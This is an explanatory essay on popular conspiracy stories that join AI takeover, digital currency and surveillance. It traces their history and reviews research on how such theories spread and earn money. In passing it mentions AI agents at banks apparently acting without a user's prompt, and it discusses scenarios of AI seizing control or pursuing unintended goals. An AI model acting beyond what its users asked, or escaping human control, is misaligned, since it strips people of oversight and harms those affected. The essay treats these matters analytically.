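# Popular stories of AI takeover through digital currency and surveillance, and how they differ from arguments about AI risk

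## What do these stories claim, and what do their terms mean?

Many popular stories describe a coming takeover by artificial intelligence (AI), or by powerful people who use it, through ordinary parts of daily life: money, household devices, identity documents and rules on where people may go. Newsletter writers, podcast hosts and partisan news sites tell many versions of these stories. A *combined story* joins AI takeover, digital currency, surveillance and control of movement into one plan or coming event.

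AI researchers also write about machines escaping human control and about small groups using AI to take power. Their work shares some terms, and occasionally some ideas, with the popular stories, so it helps to define the terms early. A recent example illustrates most of them.

### One story, step by step

On 26 October 2026, the newsletter writer Leo Hohmann (2026) reported a prediction by Ed Dowd, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, in *Former BlackRock insider warns AI cyberattack will be used to end cash*. In an interview with Clayton Morris of the YouTube podcast *Redacted*, Dowd argued that governments had first tried to introduce a central bank digital currency through vaccine passports during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that they would try again during an economic meltdown. He said the trigger could be a "rogue AI cyberattack" in which money disappears from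 banks.

Laid out in order, the story has five steps.

| Step | What Dowd or Hohmann expects or alleges | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Dowd thinks a rogue AI could strike the banks and make money disappear | Forecast |
| Crisis | Dowd expects governments to use the crisis as a pretext; Hohmann suspects that someone will stage the attack | Claim about secret intent |
| New money | Dowd expects a central bank digital currency, and calls it "the ultimate goal" | Forecast, with a claim about intent |
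| Monitoring | Dowd expects AI to check each payment and allow or refuse it, because "they want" this | Forecast, with a claim about intent |
| Limits | Dowd imagines a beef quota of 10 grams a month per household, which the checkout enforces | Hypothetical example, so a forecast at most |

None of the five is a fact about the present. The headline is also stronger than the interview. In Hohmann's headline, the attack ends cash, but in the words he quotes, Dowd speaks of an "AI-surveilled third option" beside cash and credit. The difference matters because a shopper who has used up the beef quota can still buy beef with banknotes as long as shops take them, so the last step only works if the new money replaces the old.

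Hohmann adds many claims of his own. He writes that events have "the earmarks of a false flag attack", meaning an attack whose perpetrators arrange for someone else to take the blame, and that "they've been planning this takeover for decades". He ties the takeover to the Great Reset, the World Economic Forum's name for its 2020 programme of recovery from the pandemic. In his version, the plan ends in the tokenization of everything people own, which means turning the title to a house or a car into a digital token. As evidence he cites a 2023 Hollywood film backed by Barack and Michelle Obama, which he calls perhaps the biggest clue, and a Pentagon project to keep military bases running for 90 days without outside power or supplies. He describes the Pentagon project as a response to the worry that a major war could knock out the grid, and it has no evident bearing on currency.

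The attack is the step with the most real activity around it. Three days before Hohmann's piece, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, for the news site Axios, that America's largest banks were planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Banks were also seeing unvetted activity by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Most of it came from customers who had given agents their login details, and some agents appeared to have acted without a prompt from the user. But the banks said they had seen no rogue agent activity, and no evidence of a hack, affecting customers' money or accounts. Critical industries have to do such planning, and Mills remarks that skipping it would be malpractice.

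Officials have been worried too. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance officials that the most advanced AI models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). Matthew Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that in October the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, approved tabletop drills for AI attacks on banks. The G7's cyber experts had already finished a broadly similar exercise for the financial sector on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026).

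Rebecca Terrell (2026), in *G7 Rehearses for an AI Bank Robbery*, writes that "global elites" appear to be using a string of cryptocurrency thefts to build stronger global oversight and control. The drill does little to support this claim about intent, because ministers would hold one whether they feared an attack or wanted an excuse for new powers.

The same turn appears in Health Impact News' *As Cyberattacks Increase Fear of AI Bank Access Makes Headline News* (2026). Its writer had just watched an IT team set aside all other work for a day to repair flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and calls that threat real. The writer then dismisses a later news story about AI and bank accounts as prediction presented as news, and asks whether there is an agenda. Paul Dragu (2026), in *Empty Accounts, New Money*, likewise asks whether the banking panic is "a setup". According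 to the summary of his article, banks are warning that AIs are "breaking into accounts", a much stronger claim than that customers are handing over their passwords.

### The vocabulary of money and surveillance

A *central bank digital currency* (CBDC) is digital money that is a direct liability of a central bank, as banknotes are. The balance in an ordinary bank account is also digital, but it is a commercial bank's debt to the customer, whereas the central bank itself would owe the holder of a CBDC. Whether anyone can watch or restrict how a CBDC is spent depends on its design and on the law.

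*Programmable money* carries rules on where, when or for what people can spend it, and the rules stay with the money whoever holds it. A paper voucher that works only for food is similar. A *programmable payment* instead uses ordinary money and follows a rule the user sets, such as paying the rent on the first of each month.

Dowd's beef quota would need something close to programmable money. A payment record ordinarily shows the amount and the shop but not the items bought, so someone would also have to collect itemised data from the till and link each purchase to a household.

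Hohmann's present-day example is PayPal, whose rules, he notes, forbid customers to use it to pay for legal firearms and ammunition. Here a private company is applying its terms of service to ordinary dollars, without a CBDC or programmable money. The example supports one part of his case by showing that a payment company can restrict purchases with existing technology. It weakens another part, because if such restrictions don't require a new currency, a wish to restrict purchases is a poor explanation for wanting one.

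A *stablecoin* is a privately issued digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Takeover stories often treat stablecoins and central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) as interchangeable. In *Hack the Banks*, Adam Coleman (2026) relays a warning, which he attributes to Whitney Webb, that a cyberattack will empty the banks and customers will get the same balance back in USDC, a stablecoin backed by dollars. A few lines later, a cryptocurrency crash leads to a "quantum proof central bank digital currency". USDC is a company's debt and a CBDC is a central bank's, and a law that forbids a CBDC does not necessarily affect stablecoins.

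Hohmann's phrase "crypto-based digital currency" further blurs the difference between CBDCs and cryptocurrencies, and specialists sometimes blur it too. *Down the Rabbit Hole*, a commentary by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, on fears about CBDCs, introduces CBDCs as "government-backed cryptocurrencies". Unlike a CBDC, a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is nobody's liability, and a CBDC need not use cryptocurrency technology.

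The *internet of things* consists of everyday devices, such as cameras, meters, televisions and cars, that send data over a network. A *digital identity* is an electronic credential that proves who someone is to public or private services. In a combined story, the devices collect data and the credential links it to a named person. The authorities can then block that person's payments or travel. Dowd gives digital identity this role when he says governments planned to link vaccine passports to it.

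A *conspiracy theory* explains events as the result of a powerful group's secret, harmful plan. Such a theory can be true. Richard Nixon's aides conspired to cover up the Watergate break-in, and the people who first suspected this had a correct conspiracy theory. Dowd's explanation of pandemic rules as a concealed first attempt at a CBDC fits the definition, but his expectation that criminals or machines may attack banks does not, because a person can hold that view without believing in such a plan.

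### Two plots

Underneath the details there are two basic plots. In one, people use AI to dominate other people. In the other, AI itself dominates people.

John and Nisha Whitehead (2026) tell only the first plot in *The End of Man*, an essay that the financial site ZeroHedge and the magazine *The New American* both carried in November 2026. They place the danger in the people wielding AI, and in people who stop thinking and taking responsibility for the world they are making. Caitlin Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, more bluntly dismisses the idea of a superintelligence wiping out humanity "in a fit of mechanical vengeance" and blames "the same oligarchs and empire managers as usual". Neither argument depends on AI having aims of its own.

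Researchers describe a version of this plot that they call *AI-enabled power concentration*, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain or keep power without the cooperation it used to need from others. Rulers have needed soldiers and clerks, who could refuse to do what they were told. If machines do that work, a ruler can act even if people refuse.

The journalist Terry Moran tells the second plot in *Is It The End of the World as We Know It?* (2026). He writes that serious people, including some who helped to invent the technology, now warn that AI agents might soon have the power to seize control of the world. He cites a survey in which AI experts put the odds at about 5 percent, and he believes the odds have worsened since, though he adds that most experts consider present systems nowhere near capable of it. This plot has no bankers and does not require a hostile machine. *Will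 Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a scholarly version, describes "cognitive indifference", in which a superintelligence, unlike Johnstone's vengeful machine, uses the planet's resources without regard for whether humanity exists.

The second plot has two technical terms. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Either can occur without the other. For example, engineers may notice a misaligned system and switch it off before anyone loses control of it. A government's AI that blocks purchases exactly as officials ordered may be oppressive, but it is neither misaligned nor out of control. It therefore falls outside the technical argument about how control could fail, which concerns systems that do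 things nobody ordered.

Combined stories often fail to keep the plots distinct. Hohmann's article, for example, contains three different versions of who carries out the attack. Dowd speaks of a rogue AI, which suggests a machine that nobody commands. Hohmann says that the "announced culprit" will be an enemy nation misusing AI, but he also suspects a false flag, which would make the planners themselves responsible. A machine that robs a bank on someone's orders has not gone rogue, and planners could not rely on a rogue machine to carry out a plan decades in the making.

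In one coherent reading, people with an agenda exploit a disaster they did not cause. Politicians sometimes do this, often openly. Exploiting a disaster requires far less than staging an attack, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

The mixture is more obvious in JRLMiller Group's *The Silent Coup*, an online document marked 2025 whose subtitle is a prediction that AI will seize global power by 2030. A table in the document gives probabilities for three futures. One, at 65 percent, begins when governments finish introducing CBDCs and ends in "unelected technocracy", which is rule by people. Another, at 13 percent, begins when an AI becomes aware of itself and ends in "post-human governance". The third, at 22 percent, is human resistance. The document includes no working for these figures, but by them the AI takeover predicted in the subtitle is the least likely of the three futures.

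The plots call for different remedies. Limits on what officials may do with payment data would address some fears about the first plot, but they would not restrain an AI system that ignores its operators. Better technical control over AI would help restrain such a system, but it could also serve a would-be tyrant, who wants an AI that reliably obeys.

### From a worry about design to a plan for the world

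In the RUSI commentary, written during the 2024 American election campaign, Tom Keatinge and Fiona Koeckler describe fears about digital currencies as ranging from potentially realistic concerns to beliefs far removed from reality. They sort the people who voice these fears into three groups, partly by their supposed motives. We can order the claims without guessing at motives by asking what each would require to be true.

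A British petition that closed in April 2023 with more than 31,000 signatures is at the cautious end. The signatories objected to any programmable feature in a British CBDC that might let the Bank of England control how people use their money. The government replied that neither it nor the Bank would be able to programme the currency or restrict spending, and that private wallet companies might offer such features to users who wanted them. Keatinge and Koeckler treat even this concern about the currency's design as drawing on conspiracy theories, but asking for a feature to be left out does not involve alleging a secret plan, so under the definition above it is an ordinary civil-liberties concern.

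Other claims go further and flatly predict state power. In January 2024 Donald Trump told an audience in New Hampshire that a CBDC would give the federal government "absolute control over your money". The British broadcaster and politician Nigel Farage has claimed that such currencies would give the state "total control over our lives". Both men treat as certain and complete a power that the petitioners feared officials might gain. Anyone can test such claims against the currencies that governments have designed or issued.

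Stories at the far end of the range require someone to be secretly directing events. David Icke, a former footballer and sports broadcaster, says "the plan" in the Great Reset was to introduce a digital currency so that those in charge "can just take what they want". Other writers at this end claim that elites designed both Covid-19 vaccines and digital money to enslave humanity. Keatinge and Koeckler find objective evidence for these claims "entirely absent". The decades-long plan that Hohmann alleges also belongs here. Dowd alleges a concealed purpose but says less in the reported interview about its age and reach, so his story falls somewhat nearer the middle.

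Each step along the range adds something that has to be true. For illustration, if each of the five steps in the October story had a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. A listener who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the whole story is plausible too.

The arithmetic does not show that the individual claims are false. Banks may face serious AI attacks even if nobody plans to abolish cash, and a badly designed digital currency could threaten privacy without any AI. What digital currencies can do, how far devices and identity systems reach, and whether people could lose control of AI are separate questions, and each should be judged on its own evidence.

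## Where did the combined story come from, and what joins its parts?

The combined story predates both central bank digital currencies and ChatGPT. By the mid-1970s, American evangelicals were passing on reports of a self-programming computer that would assign a number to everyone on earth, replace cash and run the world's trade. People who later retold the story changed the computer, the villains and the type of money but kept most of the plot.

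### From the Book of Revelation to a computer in Brussels

The plot's oldest source is the thirteenth chapter of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. In it, a beast rules the world, and nobody may "buy or sell" without its mark on the right hand or forehead. The mark is the beast's name or the number of its name, 666. It is a sign of allegiance, not a means of payment, and people who refuse it are shut out of trade. But the passage links worship, identification and commerce, and readers who expect a literal fulfilment have looked for one in whatever was changing commerce in their own day.

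In 1933 the Kansas preacher Gerald Winrod found it in the emblem of the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency. Shops displayed the agency's blue eagle to show that they followed its codes on wages and hours, and officials urged the public to buy only from those shops. Winrod's tract *The NRA in Prophecy*, which the University of Virginia Library has exhibited, used the emblem to argue that President Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist, Christ's final enemy. It also alleged a Jewish, Russian and satanic conspiracy.

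Interest in such readings grew after 1970, when Hal Lindsey published *The Late Great Planet Earth*. The NEH, the US government's humanities agency, says this best-seller helped popularise the rapture, a nineteenth-century doctrine that God will lift true believers to heaven in the last days. In *Refiner's Fire Doomsday Chic* (1978), a Christianity Today reviewer complained that the film version identified computer banks, peace pacts and nuclear warheads with Scripture.

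The story of the computer in Brussels dates from the same decade. *The Beast Computer in Brussels* (Panchenko, 2017) reprints the best-known version of the rumour. In it, Dr Hanrick Eldeman, supposedly chief analyst of the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, unveils "the Beast" at a crisis meeting in early 1974. The Beast is a self-programming machine that fills three storeys of the headquarters and will handle all the world's trade. Everyone will receive a number made up of three groups of six digits. A laser will tattoo it invisibly on the forehead or the back of the hand, and scanners in shops will read it, replacing credit cards.

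*The Beast Computer of Brussels* (Clay, 2024) traces the story of the computer, which never existed, to *The Rapture*, a film that the American Pentecostal preacher David Wilkerson produced in 1972. The film already places the computer in Brussels, gives it the same name and includes the laser tattoo. Evangelical networks were reporting the computer as fact within months of the film's release.

After the magazine *Christian Life* printed the story in August 1976, the writer Joe Musser sent a letter explaining that he had made up the computer for a novel and for the screenplay of Wilkerson's film. He wrote that he had seen people pass the story on as fact for three years. According to the fact-checking article *"The Beast," a supercomputer in Belgium*, the film's promoters had printed mock newspapers with convincing stories about the computer, and only small print beside the copyright notice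 identified them as fiction.

The film and Musser's letter leave little doubt that the story began as fiction. Panchenko traces it to a 1975 report by the Southwest Radio Church in Oklahoma City, but the film is three years older. The standard wording may well have taken shape in that report.

Real events made the fiction easier to believe. The Common Market's foreign ministers did meet in Brussels in November 1973, during the oil crisis, and called on Israel to give up occupied territory. Prophecy writers already expected a European confederation under the Antichrist to dominate the world. In June 1974 a shop in Ohio scanned the first barcoded item, a pack of chewing gum.

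Mary Relfe's best-seller *When Your Money Fails* (1981) then spread the rumour abroad. Relfe found 666 on shirt labels and floor tiles, and thought that debit cards would be the main instrument of economic enslavement. Greek Orthodox monks on Mount Athos read her book in translation. In 1987 one of them, Paisios, who has since been canonised, wrote that the Brussels computer had "nearly swallowed up all the countries". Russian believers later cited the story in protests against barcodes and taxpayer numbers, until the leaders of the Russian Orthodox Church had to address the matter. Some post-Soviet tellers also made the Beast part of a Jewish conspiracy, whereas the American evangelicals who started the rumour generally supported Israel.

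In 1990 the folklorist Jan Harold Brunvand described the American side of this lore in the Deseret News column *Having a devil of a time with 666 lore*. By then some people were claiming that Sweden had implanted microchips under its citizens' skin, again with three sets of six digits, and readers wrote to Brunvand that 666 was turning up in all sorts of places, including barcodes. Snopes, a fact-checking site, rates the barcode claim false. The pairs of thin lines at the start, middle and end of a barcode resemble one way of printing a 6, but they only mark for the scanner where the parts of the code begin and end. People later applied the prophecy to smart cards, and in a version that the Georgian fact-checkers at Myth Detector examined, the supercomputer has moved to 666 Fifth Avenue in New York and gives people 18-digit codes.

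People have identified vaccination with the mark of the beast for even longer. Panchenko notes that some Russian peasants refused it in the nineteenth century for that reason. The Conversation's *The COVID-19 vaccine is not linked to the mark of the beast* (2021) describes some Christians making the same claim about Covid-19 vaccines.

### World government, technocrats and the Great Reset

The planners barely matter in the Brussels rumour, because the prophecy already explains why the machine exists. More political writers named the planners. In September 1990 President George H. W. Bush spoke to Congress of a "new world order", meaning cooperation among states after the Cold War. The next year the television preacher Pat Robertson used the phrase as the title of a best-seller, in which he presented the new world order as the result of a long plan for world government involving Freemasons,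 bankers and the Illuminati. A law professor founded the historical Illuminati in Bavaria in 1776, and the society soon disappeared.

A separate and largely secular line of the story begins with the technocracy movement of the 1930s. Its leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run the North American economy and to measure value in energy instead of money. The movement's *Technocracy Study Course* (1934) proposed energy certificates that would identify their holders, could not be transferred, and would expire at the end of an accounting period. Planners would use the record of what each person consumed to decide what to produce.

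This was a real, public proposal, and it comes close to programmable money as defined earlier. No government adopted it, and the movement soon faded.

Patrick Wood, an American writer, argues that the plan survived. In the late 1970s Wood and the economist Antony Sutton wrote *Trilaterals over Washington*, about the Trilateral Commission, a private forum of politicians, business people and academics that the banker David Rockefeller founded in 1973. Wood's *Technocracy Rising* (2015) presents the Commission as the movement's heir, and smart electricity grids and sustainable development as its methods. Wood links the movement to the Commission through Zbigniew Brzezinski, who helped Rockefeller found the Commission and whose book *Between Two Ages* (1970) described a future society shaped by technology and electronics.

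The energy certificate is good evidence that some people once wanted a currency that tracked consumption, but it does little to support the claim that today's central bankers inherited the idea from them. Wood would need to show that the people designing digital currencies took the idea from the technocrats. A resemblance is not enough, because anyone who wants to ration goods by computer will arrive at something similar.

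The pandemic brought the religious and secular lines together. In June 2020 the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that is funded by large companies and runs the annual meeting in Davos, launched its Great Reset with the future King Charles III. The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, called for fairer markets, investment in shared goals such as sustainability, and the use of new technology for the public good. The Forum can lobby and hold meetings, but it cannot make law. *COVID-19: The Great Reset*, the book that Schwab and Thierry Malleret published that July, includes a section on how pandemic surveillance could lead to dystopia.

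The programme still suited a story about planners because it was grand and vague, its promoters were rich, and Schwab openly described the pandemic as an opportunity. But it was launched months after the outbreak, so it is not evidence that the Forum or its allies caused or invented the emergency.

Critics soon linked the Great Reset to a 2016 essay that the Danish politician Ida Auken had written for the Forum. Its narrator is a city dweller in 2030 who owns nothing, rents everything and has no real privacy. The Forum turned this into "You'll own nothing. And you'll be happy." in a video of predictions. Auken later added a note saying that the essay did not describe her utopia and was meant to start a discussion about where technology might lead. The narrator worries that someone might use the records of everything she does against her, and also mentions that AI and robots have taken over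 much of the work.

By 2016, one short text from an unpopular elite body already contained AI, surveillance and the end of private property. It did not mention central bank digital currency, which entered the story when central banks moved from studies to trials, with China starting pilots and the Bahamas launching a currency in 2020. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, storytellers could attribute the monitoring, and even the crisis itself, to a technology their audience had used. Dowd's story of a rogue AI that attacks the banks belongs to this last stage.

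### Two explanations of why the parts join

In *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Barkun sorted conspiracy theories by scope. An *event conspiracy* explains a single occurrence, such as an assassination. In a *systemic conspiracy*, one organisation seeks control of a country, a region or the world. A *superconspiracy* links many plots in a hierarchy, with a distant and all-powerful force at the top.

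The October story can be any of these, depending on how much of it a person accepts. A staged attack on the banks would be an event conspiracy. If central bankers staged it to control the population, it would be a systemic conspiracy. Hohmann's version, in which the pandemic, the attack and the Great Reset are all parts of a takeover prepared over decades, is a superconspiracy.

According to American Heritage's *Conspiracy Theory*, theories about one event mostly fade with the generation that lived through it, whereas broader superconspiracies can keep believers for decades and sometimes centuries. The history of the mark fits this pattern, since believers could apply the prediction to another technology when the Common Market did not tattoo anyone.

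*Millennialism* is the belief that a final struggle will soon transform the world. Older forms of it developed the themes of a single tradition, religious or secular. In what Barkun calls *improvisational millennialism*, people combine ideas from unrelated sources into new belief systems. His best-known example, which The Christian Century retells in its review of the book, combines Illuminati lore with beliefs about visitors from space. A story made from Revelation, a 1930s engineering movement and a Davos slogan is similarly eclectic.

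This account describes the mixture well, but it does not explain why a particular person believes the mixture. Barkun's meaning of "conspiracy theory" is also narrower than the definition given earlier. In *Conspiracy Theories as Stigmatized Knowledge* he separates conspiracies, which are actual covert plots, from conspiracy theories, which he calls templates that people impose on events to make them appear orderly. That usage leaves little room for a theory that turns out to be correct.

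For *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994), Ted Goertzel surveyed 348 residents of south-western New Jersey about ten conspiracy theories. Most respondents thought several of the theories were at least probably true, and people who believed one were more likely to believe others. Goertzel suggested that such beliefs form a *monological belief system*, in which each belief serves as evidence for the rest. If so, someone who thinks officials exaggerated Covid-19 to control the public would need little further proof that officials want digital money for the same purpose.

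The survey found that people who held one of the beliefs were more likely to hold the others, but a correlation cannot show that the beliefs support each other. A person who distrusts all officials might accept each theory separately and give the same answers.

Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, objects on different grounds, arguing that the research behind the label is wrong or misleading and that there is nothing odd about letting one judgement inform another. A customer who has caught a bank hiding its fees has good reason to be suspicious of its next letter. The mistake is giving the earlier case the wrong weight, which a correlation does not measure.

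Later studies also found more variety than Goertzel's term implies. Franks, Bangerter and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond "monologicality"?*, describe believers whose worldviews differ considerably. Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, in *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?*, examined 27 theories in two national surveys and concluded that findings about conspiracy belief depend on which theories a survey includes. Goertzel's idea is therefore plausible for some believers, but it may not apply to everyone who repeats part of the combined story.

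### Turning posts into a network

Researchers can also study the stories themselves. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) presents software that processes thousands of posts and draws a network of who does what to whom.

They compared two American cases. Pizzagate was the false 2016 theory that Hillary Clinton and her associates ran a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria. Bridgegate was a real plot in which allies of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in September 2013 to punish a mayor who had not endorsed him. The Supreme Court later threw out the resulting fraud convictions because the plotters had not sought money or property, but it accepted that they had closed the lanes for political revenge.

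The method has five main steps.

1. The software breaks each sentence into short statements with two actors and a relation, such as "emails, stolen from, John Podesta". An actor can be a person, a place or a thing. The software also replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, where it can.
2. It gathers the phrases that refer to the same actor, so that "Clinton" and "Hillary" count as one.
3. It divides each actor into roles. A language model turns every phrase into a list of numbers, phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software groups them. "Clinton Foundation" then becomes a separate role from "Clinton campaign".
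4. It labels the link between two actors with the verbs most typical of that pair.
5. It looks for clusters of actors with many links among themselves. The clustering program gives slightly different answers each time, so the researchers ran it repeatedly. In Pizzagate, actors that landed together in at least 70 percent of runs formed the core of a cluster.

In the fourth step, the software computes ln(P_pair / P_corpus) for each verb, where P_pair is the verb's share of all verbs in sentences that mention both actors, and P_corpus is its share in the whole collection. If "threatens" makes up 2 percent of the verbs between two actors but 0.1 percent overall, its score is ln 20, or about 3. A verb such as "is", which is equally common everywhere, scores about zero, so the software discards it.

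Tangherlini and colleagues checked the results against diagrams of both cases that the *New York Times* had drawn by hand, with expert labels on the links. The software recovered about 84 percent of the labelled relations for Pizzagate and 83 percent for Bridgegate.

| | Pizzagate | Bridgegate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 17,498 forum posts | 385 news reports |
| Sentences | 42,979 | 20,433 |
| Roles found | 88 | 144 |
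| Time for the full cast to appear | About one month | Nearly six years |
| Effect of removing a central element | The clusters separate when WikiLeaks goes | The network holds when the aide Bridget Kelly goes |

The last row shows the main finding. Pizzagate drew on four areas that otherwise have little to do with each other: Democratic politics, the Podesta brothers, casual dining, and child trafficking and satanism. The theorists connected them only through the emails of John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, which WikiLeaks had published and in which they claimed to find coded messages. When the researchers deleted the links that ran through WikiLeaks, the four areas were no longer connected. The people in Bridgegate, by contrast, already knew each other through New Jersey politics and would have been connected even without the lane closures.

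Tangherlini and colleagues say that two case studies are not enough to generalise from, and they offer the contrast as a hypothesis. They chose these two cases partly because the newspaper diagrams existed.

The source materials also differ. Forum users can bring in anything they like, while the Bridgegate archive contains only news reports from outlets covering northern New Jersey that someone had already classified as being about the lane closures. Some of the contrast may therefore come from comparing forums with newspapers. Real plots can also cross domains. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent part of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, and a single memo found in a White House aide's office did much to expose the connection. A network map of that affair could have looked somewhat like the one for Pizzagate. The method can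 show which link a story depends on, but someone still has to investigate whether the link is real.

### Separate pandemic theories begin to meet

The same group applied its method to the pandemic almost as it began. For Shahsavari, Tangherlini and colleagues (2020), in *Conspiracy in the Time of Corona*, the material included 14,712 posts from the forum 4chan, written between 28 March and 17 April 2020, and 4,377 from Reddit. The software found 52 clusters, and the researchers traced four main theories through them:

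- 5G mobile networks caused the disease or made it deadly.
- The virus was a biological weapon, or had escaped from a laboratory.
- A global cabal was using a mild illness as a hoax.
- Bill Gates was using vaccination as cover for worldwide surveillance.

The theories contradict each other, since a hoax about a mild illness cannot also be a lethal weapon, but they shared actors who let tellers move from one theory to another. For instance, the supposed Chinese origin of the virus was linked to the 5G theory through Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment. When the researchers started from words about vaccines and followed the links, they also reached 5G and Gates. In one 4chan statement from 9 April, a "satanic cabal" is using the crisis to force through a vaccination and identity programme, which is close to the old mark of the beast story with a new villain.

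Shahsavari and colleagues saw theories competing for attention and beginning to connect, and thought they might eventually merge into one. They also noted that the pandemic theorists had no single body of secret knowledge, equivalent to the Podesta emails, to hold everything together. The study is useful evidence of how stories can join, but it is a weak basis for saying how often this happens, because its window was about three weeks long, many posts had no reliable date, and the researchers had chosen threads that were already about the virus.

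### What links AI to money?

A reader can apply the deletion test to the combined story by hand, but the result is an interpretation rather than a measurement.

Most of the plot works without AI, and Relfe told it with debit cards and a large computer. Officials or companies can also block purchases without digital currency, through ordinary accounts, as Hohmann's own PayPal example shows. But without a record of who bought what, the AI has nothing to check. That record is the practical connection between AI and money, and banks already use it when they run machine learning over payment data to catch fraud.

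The parts are connected only by what the technology can do. Software that can examine every payment might serve a fraud department, a tax office or a secret police force, and nothing in the technology determines which. To turn a record of payments into a takeover, the storyteller has to add someone who wants control and is arranging events to get it. Without that person, an AI attack on banks, a central bank's pilot project and a rule about travel are separate news items. Religious versions take the intention from the Book of Revelation, while secular versions attribute it to the planners.

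Theorists read the Forum's essay and slogan as admissions, much as Pizzagate believers read Podesta's emails. The texts are genuine in both cases, but the emails were private, while the Forum published its material openly, including in a video. It would be odd to announce a secret plan this way, and critics can argue directly with what the Forum published.

### How a real warning enters the story

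In June 2026, Endtime Ministries, an American group that reads current events as signs of biblical prophecy, added a government warning about AI to its account of the last days. The original warning is public, so we can compare it with the group's version.

On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a short joint statement. They wrote that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and that the most advanced models will exceed what industry expects. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added. The NSA published the American text as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), and Australia published the same warning as *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

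The rest advises company boards to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who has access to what, and rehearse for a breach. The officials say these actions "are not new", and they expect AI to help defenders as well. They do not discuss currency, digital identity or world government.

Endtime Ministries published *AI's Power to Destroy National Governments* a day later. Its first paragraph summarizes the warning fairly, if dramatically, and links to a *Guardian* report but not to the statement itself. The writer then asks whether AI could erode national sovereignty, a subject the officials had not raised, and turns to the prophecy of a world empire in which ten kings hand their power to the Antichrist. The writer admits that Scripture does not mention AI, but thinks it "highly likely" that a "demonically possessed dictator"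 could use it.

| | Five Eyes statement | Endtime Ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Faster and larger cyberattacks | The end of national independence |
| Who is responsible | Criminals and other attackers | The Antichrist, with power from Satan |
| When | Within months | As the end times approach |
| What to do | Update software and limit access | Recognise the signs of prophecy |

A reader who checked the article's first paragraph against the news would find it accurate. The article then uses a warning about weak computer systems as evidence for a prediction about world government, but the agencies' authority supports only the warning.

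The article also ties in new American restrictions on Anthropic's AI model Fable. IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* reports that the Trump administration had moved that month to bar foreign nationals from using it. This is an awkward example of fading sovereignty, since a national government was telling a company in its own country whom it could serve.

Prophecy Update's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) uses a simpler method. It reposts a news story about the warning, and only the blog's name suggests the link to prophecy. The story attributes the warning to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the bodies that supervise intelligence services, but the heads of the cyber security agencies signed it. The error changes little, though it would make the warning hard to find for a reader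 searching under the council's name.

A week after its article on AI, Endtime Ministries published *Is a Central Bank Digital Currency the Mark of the Beast?*, in which Bryan Smith answers no. He says that the mark will be a test of loyalty and that Scripture does not identify it with any technology. Digital payments, biometric identification and AI, he argues, only make the prophesied system easier to run. This claim is more careful than the Brussels rumour and much harder to refute. Musser could show that the Beast computer did not exist, but no comparable discovery could count against a claim that technology in general is preparing the way for the prophesied system. Smith even discusses a move in Congress to block an American digital currency until the end of 2030, but concludes that the trend continues through stablecoins and other digital payments.

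## How do the stories spread, and who earns from them?

Many of the combined stories spread through podcasts and email newsletters, whose audiences outsiders can rarely count. Telegram, a messaging app with light moderation, is easier to study because anyone can read its public channels, where only administrators post, and forwarded messages carry a label showing where they came from. Researchers have used these labels to map how conspiracy theories spread, and have followed links in the messages to shops and fundraising pages.

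### Following the links to the money

*The Conspiracy Money Machine* (Imperati, La Morgia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the business around Telegram's conspiracy channels has turned over almost $71 million. The first version of the paper, from 2023, put the figure at more than $90 million. A later draft, which supplies the detailed figures below, put it at almost $66 million.

Imperati and colleagues began with a public collection of 120,979 Telegram channels and almost 500 million messages, which ends in July 2022. They found the conspiracy channels in three steps.

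1. They took lists of conspiracy-related YouTube channels, Reddit forums and websites from earlier research, and searched Telegram for links to them. At least one such link turned up in 11,713 channels. ZeroHedge, the site that later carried the Whiteheads' essay, had more matches than any other website.
2. They drew a network in which a channel connects to every channel whose messages it forwards. A clustering program divided the network into 47 communities that forward mostly among themselves. Four communities stood out: in one, 86 percent of the channels had posted a listed link, and in the other three more than 40 percent had.
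3. They treated all 17,950 channels in those four communities as candidates, although roughly half had never posted a listed link. Three researchers then read the 414 biggest channels in that half, and rejected 121 because they did not all agree that the channel explicitly promoted a conspiracy theory.

That left 17,829 channels, about 15 percent of the collection. The researchers included the smaller channels that had no listed link without reading them. If they would have rejected about 29 percent of those, the same share as among the channels they did read, the count includes well over 2,000 channels that do not belong.

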